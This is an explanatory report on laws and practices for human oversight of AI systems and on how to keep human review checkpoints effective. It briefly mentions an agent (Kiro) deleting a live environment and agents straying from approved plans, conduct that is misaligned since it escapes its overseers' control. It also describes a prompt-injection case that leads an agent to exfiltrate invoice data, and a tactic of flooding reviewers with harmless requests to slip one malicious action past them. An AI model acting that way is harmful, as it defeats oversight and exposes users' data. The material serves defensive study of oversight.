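The AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including many that companies and governments use for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers (the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it.

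For most systems, this does not require anyone to approve each decision, so the overseer can be what Baum and Laux call a switch instead of a gate. The exception is software that identifies people remotely, for instance by matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities.

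Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first time EU law has explicitly named a cognitive bias. They point out that the duty falls on the provider, while the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls many of the causes, such as workload. A provider might also conclude that an on-screen warning is enough. A warning would probably achieve little, since faulty advice misled even the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

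The duty would also be hard to enforce. A regulator can't tell from one wrong approval whether the reviewer deferred to the software or made an ordinary mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect cases to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions and the time stamps on decisions.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

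None of these duties applies yet. The main high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Systems already in use by those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could avoid these rules indefinitely, though Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a company could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still break Article 22 if its staff in practice let the software decide.

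### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since reversed its default on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A company can now make most significant decisions by software alone without qualifying for one of the old exceptions. It still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the data, and the stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive information, such as health or ethnicity.

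In exchange, the company must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and have a person intervene if they ask. A British lender can therefore let software refuse applicants and involve a person only when an applicant asks. The difference from the EU may be modest for loans, because an EU lender can often rely on a contract or the customer's consent to automate the decision.

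British law treats a decision as fully automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so a token reviewer still doesn't count. But the consequence for a company caught using one is milder, because it no longer has to justify automating the decision and usually only has to provide the safeguards.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms can use software to remove a post and must involve qualified staff only if the user complains. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) questions whether such a late review can repair the harm.

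### The United States

No general federal law gives Americans a right to a human decision. California comes closest. Its privacy regulations cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and health care, and businesses already using automated decision tools must comply by 1 January 2027.

California's rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This definition is almost as demanding as the AEPD's, though it doesn't mention time. If nobody meets all three conditions, the business can still automate the decision, but it must notify the consumer and usually offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

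Several states are stricter about health insurance. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another competent licensed clinician to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Texas bars automated systems from making such denials, wholly or partly. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgement, apparently to stop doctors from signing denials in batches. Software can generally still approve care, as it can under the WISeR pilot.

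State insurance laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage plans or to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves. However, a federal rule requires a physician or other suitable professional to review a Medicare Advantage plan's medical-necessity denials before the plan issues them. That rule was already in force when, according to the plaintiffs, UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care. If they are right, the rule did not stop software from effectively making decisions reserved for clinicians.

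Federal guidance from 2025 tells agencies to ensure human oversight of AI that has a major effect on people's rights or safety, but agencies can grant themselves waivers. The White House has also published a national policy framework for AI, but it is not a law. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) lists Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among the states building stronger rules for their own agencies. Spatola, a social psychologist, warns that oversight could become "procedural theater". In Spatola's research, people who got used to direct answers from an AI system became worse at noticing its obvious errors.

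The state protections may not last. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Why the payment change falls outside

Changing the duplicate-charge code could affect thousands of customers, but it isn't a decision about any of them individually, so Article 22 and its British and Californian counterparts don't apply. The change also doesn't resemble the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk. The Commission estimated that only 5–15% of AI systems would be high-risk. Most of the code that Meta merges automatically would also fall outside that category, as would the live environment that Kiro deleted at Amazon. The AI Act exempts purely military systems, so a European version of Maven wouldn't have to follow its oversight rules.

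Some industries have rules about software changes. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to record, test, assess and approve changes to their computer systems, but it does not specify that a person must approve each one. The payments company could argue that an automated reviewer's approval is enough, though its regulator might disagree.

Companies also have to consider lawsuits. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* explains the Learned Hand formula, which American courts sometimes use to decide whether someone was negligent. Under the formula, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. This is close to the earlier rule for deciding whether to keep a check. If a $6 review would prevent an average of $10 in losses,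 skipping it could be negligent.

Liability could restore an incentive to keep useful checks. The payments company would have had no reason to drop the $6 review if customers could have recovered the four-fifths of the losses that they bore. However, customers normally have to prove negligence, even though they know least about how the company reviewed its code, and American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

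### Who is responsible for code nobody read?

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* uses StrongDM's ban on human code review to ask who would be liable if a flaw nobody had seen broke a customer's security. Liability could fall on the engineers who designed the process, the company that built the AI model, or the company that sold the product.

The seller is the obvious party to hold liable first, because it made promises to the customer whether or not anyone read the code. But its contract may exclude most of that liability. The Stanford article notes that companies still use disclaimers from when engineers wrote and reviewed every line. Those disclaimers now cover the absence of human review as well as mistakes by reviewers.

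It might not help customers much to learn that agents wrote the code, other agents tested it, and the scores passed a threshold, because there is no accepted standard for a sufficient score. The article suggests that vendors could offer a warranty tied to test results, but says nobody has done so, partly because insurers don't know how to price the risk.

European consumers will have more protection under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. As Htin notes, courts can presume a link between a product and the harm when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, though the company can try to rebut that presumption. The directive covers harm to individuals, such as injury or damaged property, but not a business's lost profits, so a company that bought faulty security software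 would probably still depend on its contract for compensation.

### Do human oversight laws protect anyone?

In a 2022 critique, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed about 40 policies that required human oversight. He argued that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can adopt a questionable algorithm and assure the public that someone will catch its mistakes.

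The first part of Green's argument fits much of the experimental evidence, although reviewers who catch 40% of errors still have some effect. The second part is harder to establish, because it requires knowing that an agency would have rejected the algorithm without a human reviewer to point to. UnitedHealth's defence of nH Predict shows why the concern is reasonable. The company points partly to the staff who make the decisions, but outsiders can't easily check how much the prediction influenced those staff.

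Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that their proposed oversight works. An agency could proceed only after the public had a chance to review its case. This puts a heavier burden on automation than Article 14 does. It could also delay useful systems, such as one that would keep fewer defendants in jail without increasing missed court dates. To avoid that, agencies should have to compare the algorithm with the human decisions it would replace, including the errors people make.

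Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, agree that legislators often add people carelessly, but they take no general position on whether people or algorithms should decide. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A legislator adds a person who is good at the unusual cases that software handles badly, and expects to get the strengths of both. But a clerk who gets 300 applications a day, each with the score already at the top, may never notice which ones are unusual.

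Crootof and colleagues also argue that laws should specify what the person is there to do. For example, a clerk who has to catch errors needs the original documents and the power to overrule the software, while a clerk who is there to make applicants feel respected needs time to talk to them. Some people are only "warm bodies" who satisfy a requirement but have no workable job. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the person and the software as one system, and cite railways and nuclear reactors as models. Htin gives the example of American railway rules on train control, which require training in the limits of the automation.

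A person whose role in an automated system is unworkable can still be blamed when the system fails. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, called this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

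Htin applies the idea to a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car's software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, while the safety driver was reportedly streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber, which settled with the victim's family. The driver later pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. Federal investigators blamed the driver's distraction but also criticised Uber for poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers.

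The driver could have watched the road, so the case isn't pure scapegoating. But Uber had given one person the job of monitoring a car that usually drove itself, and decades of research showed that people do this badly. An engineer who has to approve 300 agent changes a day would be in a similar position. Accountability made the students in the flight simulator more careful, but they had time to check the gauges. Punishing the engineer for a bad approval won't give them more time to review each change.

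### What a legal duty can secure

The best reply to these critics is that a company can decide how much authority and time its reviewers get if it has no legal duty. A clinician who has to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length can't demand more freedom if the company set that target to save money. Article 26 would give an overseer's complaint about such a target some legal force, and the AEPD's test lets a regulator ask whether the reviewer had enough time.

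A written commitment that people will make decisions can matter even when a company may not have honoured it. UnitedHealth's patients had one in their plan documents, and without it they would have found it much harder to get internal records that could show what the clinicians did.

Record-keeping rules help for the same reason, although six months of logs may not be enough to measure how often a reviewer catches errors. A lender that makes 1,000 decisions a month, with one serious error in every 2,000, would have about three serious errors in its logs. A regulator could learn almost nothing about the reviewer's catch rate from those three, but could use the time stamps on all 6,000 decisions to check whether anyone had time to read the files.

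None of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, but regulators and courts will have to decide whether a reviewer who misses nine errors in ten meets that standard.

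## How can a human checkpoint be kept effective when AI is the default?

No law sets a minimum share of errors that human reviewers must catch, so a company largely decides how well its checkpoints work. It chooses which actions people review, what they see on the screen, how many requests they get in a day and what happens to them if they refuse one. Changing these conditions looks more promising than changing how reviewers think, although researchers have rarely tested either approach on people who review AI agents' work for a living.

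### Setting the default by consequence

A company can set different defaults for different actions. The agent can change the wording on receipts without approval, and anyone who wants a person to approve such changes should have to justify it. A person should keep approving changes to the refund code until someone produces evidence that removing that check is safe. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend much the same division, with automated rules for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for those that are irreversible, high-impact, unfamiliar or directed outside the organisation.

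An action is reversible only if someone will notice the mistake in time and can undo its effects. The company therefore has to ask what will be out of its control by the time anyone notices.

People may also disagree about which actions are risky. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had AI personas label 125 agent actions. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human reviewers may differ less, but a team in a hurry will be tempted to label actions as the pragmatic persona did. It is safer to have someone who isn't waiting for the release write the list in advance, and to send anything that isn't on it to a person. Amazon's reset applied to whole systems and required two reviews per change. That is crude, since a spelling correction at checkout needs as much review as a new payment rule, but it leaves little room for disagreement.

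To remove a person from an irreversible action, a company should have to show how many errors only that person catches. The evidence should lapse when the company replaces the agent or its automated reviewer, because the new one may make different mistakes.

### Approving plans and their combined effects

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single prompts, which suggests that people have more to contribute when they see a plan. For the duplicate-charge fix, a plan might show that the agent intends to test its code on real accounts. But the agent may not follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its actions. Plan approval therefore needs software that compares each action with the plan and stops the agent when the two differ.

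People can also accept a bad plan because it sounds sensible. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this with questions in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, and planted errors in three of the five. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third answered both kinds of question, and a control group got none.

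The assumptions group accepted faulty work least often and the what-if group most often, but neither differed significantly from the control group. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, however, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of judging the work correctly. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so reviewers allowed to choose could have picked the questions associated with the most accepted errors.

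A reviewer who approves steps one at a time can miss harm that comes only from their combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so even a careful reviewer has no reason to refuse.

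Under the proposal, reviewers judge each action by its consequences. Separate software records what the agent does and tracks which files came from which sources, without relying on the agent's account. When the agent asks to act, the screen shows the user's original restriction word for word, along with the exact tool, file and recipient. It also shows the combined effect in one sentence, in this case that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that sentence. The reviewer, not the software, decides whether the action breaks the restriction.

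Hossain and colleagues tested four screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
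| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts at all. The last two screens contained the same facts, and the difference between their results could be due to chance. After adjustment, the new screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

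Reviewers also took about twice as long per request with the new screen as with a short description, and they refused slightly more legitimate work. When a violation depended on a chain of several files, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they used the log or the new screen. Nobody has yet tested what reviewers do when the summary is wrong. In a separate test, the tracking software missed or could not assess 13 of 120 violations, and a reviewer who trusts the summary might approve those without opening the log.

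### How many requests can one person handle?

Turan simulated a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate. Up to a capacity of C requests, the reviewer catches every dangerous action. After that, the chance of catching one is

r = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never less than 0.2

where n is the number of requests so far. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions by the 35th request and 20% from the 65th onwards. An AI model scored the risk of the 125 actions, and the simulation varied how many of them went to the reviewer.

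| Capacity | Best share to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Got through when the reviewer saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the simulation, sending every action to a person was less safe than letting some through unreviewed. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumption about fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The percentages also don't transfer to ordinary work. Turan judged that 83 of the 125 actions needed a person's approval or should not happen at all, but most of what an agent does is harmless, so the best share to send for review would probably be much lower. The simulation also overstates how well people review, because it assumes a fresh reviewer never misses anything, while Anthropic's testers missed about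 five in six dangerous commands from the start.

The model is still useful for thinking about attacks. Suppose an attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones, and the reviewer can handle 25 approval requests before starting to tire. If the system sends 88% of routine actions for approval, the malicious one gets through 40% of the time. If it sends 26%, the reviewer catches the malicious action, and the attacker would need about 100 harmless ones to reach the reviewer's limit.

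The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how many changes a reviewer can check in a day. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. In six hours, a reviewer could check 33 changes at the slower pace or 62 at the faster one. The extra time may not have caused the better results, since people who suspected a defect had a reason to keep looking. Cutting a reviewer's load from 62 changes to 33 might therefore catch few extra errors. But a manager who plans for 62 a day leaves no time for the longer reviews in which participants caught defects.

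At 10.8 minutes per change, a firm with 140 changes a day would need more than four reviewers to read them all. If only a fifth are hard to reverse, one person can review those 28 in about five hours.

Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load per reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the company slows the agents down, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. Without such a rule, extra requests reduce the time for each review.

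Too little work is also a risk. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth contrasts people exhausted by checking with people who approve almost everything and stop paying attention. He cites a survey of 1,488 workers in which a high degree of AI oversight was associated with 12% more mental fatigue. He suggests limiting the number of systems one person supervises and setting aside part of the day for other work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks and rotation between tasks, including between work with and without AI. Turan's formula can't show how often people should rotate, because it assumes that the reviewer never recovers.

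### Measuring the catch rate

If one change in 2,000 contains a serious error, someone who reviews 33 changes a day will see one about every 60 working days and take nearly ten years to see 40. A company can show a reviewer that many in months by planting known errors.

If the reviewer catches 20 of 40 planted errors, the catch rate is 50%, with a margin of

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.15

or about 15 percentage points either way. The true rate for errors of that kind probably lies between 35% and 65%. That is precise enough to rule out a reviewer who catches 10%, but not to notice a decline from 50% to 40%. Halving the margin takes four times as many errors. With very few, the result means little: in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), AI auditors found 10 of 12 planted defects, and the 95% interval ran from 55% to 95%.

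The company must also count how often reviewers reject good work, since someone who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test of automated checks on 65 planted defects and 69 sound changes. The checks stopped 64 of the defects. Of the AI reviewers the team had compared, the one it chose detected the most defects but also wrongly rejected the most sound changes.

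The kind of error planted matters as much as the number. *Looks Fine to Me* found that results varied widely between tasks. A company should therefore plant several kinds, preferably based on its own incidents. Reid and colleagues suggest replaying near misses and comparing what reviewers catch at their usual workload with what they catch when they have plenty of time. If reviewers catch 70% with plenty of time but 30% at their usual workload, they need fewer requests. If they catch 35% with plenty of time and 30% at their usual workload, they need better information or a better knowledge of the system.

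Forty reviews of 10.8 minutes take about seven hours, plus the time needed to prepare the errors. The software must block the release of a planted error even if the reviewer approves it. Planting two errors a week among 165 reviews would make errors about 24 times as common as usual, which inflates the measured rate. It may also keep reviewers more alert, as long as the company keeps planting errors.

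Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge performance. Reviewers would then have a reason to learn what planted errors look like instead of looking for real ones. Mitchell and colleagues propose giving reviewers who miss errors a break, a rotation or more training.

### Trials of measures against automation bias

Asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's answer has worked fairly well for simple decisions. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), measures that withhold the answer or require a judgement first have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations. But the same review describes a trial with 373 people in which three such measures did not reduce bias in judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Users may also resist these measures. Ghosh and colleagues note that people in earlier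 research often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

Forming an opinion before seeing an AI's advice doesn't guarantee that people will keep it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample and then saw an AI's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and overturned a correct judgement 38 times, so on this measure the advice made them slightly less accurate. Time pressure did not make wrong switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

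Before reading the agent's refund code, an engineer could write a test that fails if the code ignores refunds, however convincing the code looks. This would be a stronger check than recording an opinion. None of these trials included this step, and it helps only if the engineer thinks of the right test.

Warnings take less effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced the bias people picked up from a faulty AI in experiments with a fictitious diagnostic task. But the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most silent defects even though they had been warned about the limits of the automated checks.

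The evidence for training is weaker. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public, which suggests that training may help. But cadets differ from the public in many other ways, and 20 hours of AI training did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from faulty advice.

### Skill, authority and targets

Practice without AI is meant to slow deskilling. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving some decisions for people, which also produces examples for training AI systems. Engineers at the payments company might write one fix in 20 by hand. This would slow their work somewhat, and nobody knows whether one in 20 is enough. The company could find out by comparing how many planted errors engineers catch with and without the practice.

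A reviewer who finds a problem also needs the power to act on it. Reid and colleagues list stopping an agent, pausing a workflow, revoking access and undoing actions that have not yet taken full effect. That power must extend beyond a single case. Robodebt's tribunals could cancel one person's debt but not the formula used to calculate it. An engineer who rejects the same faulty refund change five times should be able to stop the agent from producing a sixth. Some stops will be mistaken, so reviewers need to know they won't be penalized for a reasonable one.

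Output targets discourage careful review. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for automation bias came from online workers who had no stake in the decisions and wanted to finish quickly. Studies of experts on realistic tasks found weaker effects or none. The experts also knew more, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of incentives. Several trials with doctors have since found large effects. But a company that rewards engineers for the number of reviews they complete gives them the same reason to hurry as the online workers had.

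Mitchell and colleagues would remove such targets and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from being the reviewer. Without a target, some reviewers may let the queue grow. It would be better to manage reviewers by their results on planted errors and good changes than by their speed, provided managers use the results to fix workloads and not to rank people.

### Would the money do more elsewhere?

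An engineering manager could object that all this effort goes into human review, which will always be unreliable. Reviewing 35,000 changes a year at $6 each costs $210,000. The company could instead spend that on sandboxes, rollback and automated reviewers, none of which get tired. Hallsworth points to research suggesting that the more accurate AI becomes, the more it costs to pay someone to supervise it.

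Human review can cost more than it saves when other safeguards limit the damage from errors. Suppose the company releases each change to 1% of shops first and always notices a serious error before going further. An error that would have cost $50,000 now costs $500, and a reviewer who catches 40% of such errors saves only 10 cents per change, while reviews cost $6 per change. If the full error would have cost $5 million, it still costs $50,000 in the early release, and the reviewer saves $10 per change, which is more than the reviews cost.

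Automated checks can also prevent harm without waiting for a person. When Hossain and colleagues let their tracking software block actions, one agent acted unsafely in 6 of 120 malicious test runs, down from 52, and another in 7, down from 58. Each agent completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), AI supervisors watched other agents and could intervene. A small open-weight model prevented nearly as much damage as the best supervisor, which suggests that this kind of oversight doesn't have to be expensive. But another supervisor intervened in 8 of 25 runs that were going well.

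This is a strong case for building those protections first, but a weaker one for removing people, because a sandbox can't contain a refund once the money has left, and a rollback starts only after someone notices the problem. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a live system in which people had spotted about 70% of incidents by looking at what users saw. Tests had caught almost none of the failures whose output looked plausible. The developers then built software that checks every day for the patterns people had found. It recognises known problems, but it detected none of the four previously unseen incidents it was tested on.

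When a person finds a new kind of failure, software can therefore check for it from then on. But people in that system found failures after they had happened, some of them weeks later, so the company also needs a person to review irreversible actions before they happen.

Hossain and colleagues propose that when their software returns "unknown" because its records are incomplete, the case should go to a person with a note of what is missing. Blocking every unknown action instead reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7% in a test with missing records. The payments company could let the agent work freely in a sandbox, have software block clear violations, and reserve its reviewer for the unknown cases and the release of code that moves money. But people may also find the unknown cases hard to judge, so the company should plant some of its errors there. A catch rate measured on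 ordinary changes could be much too optimistic.
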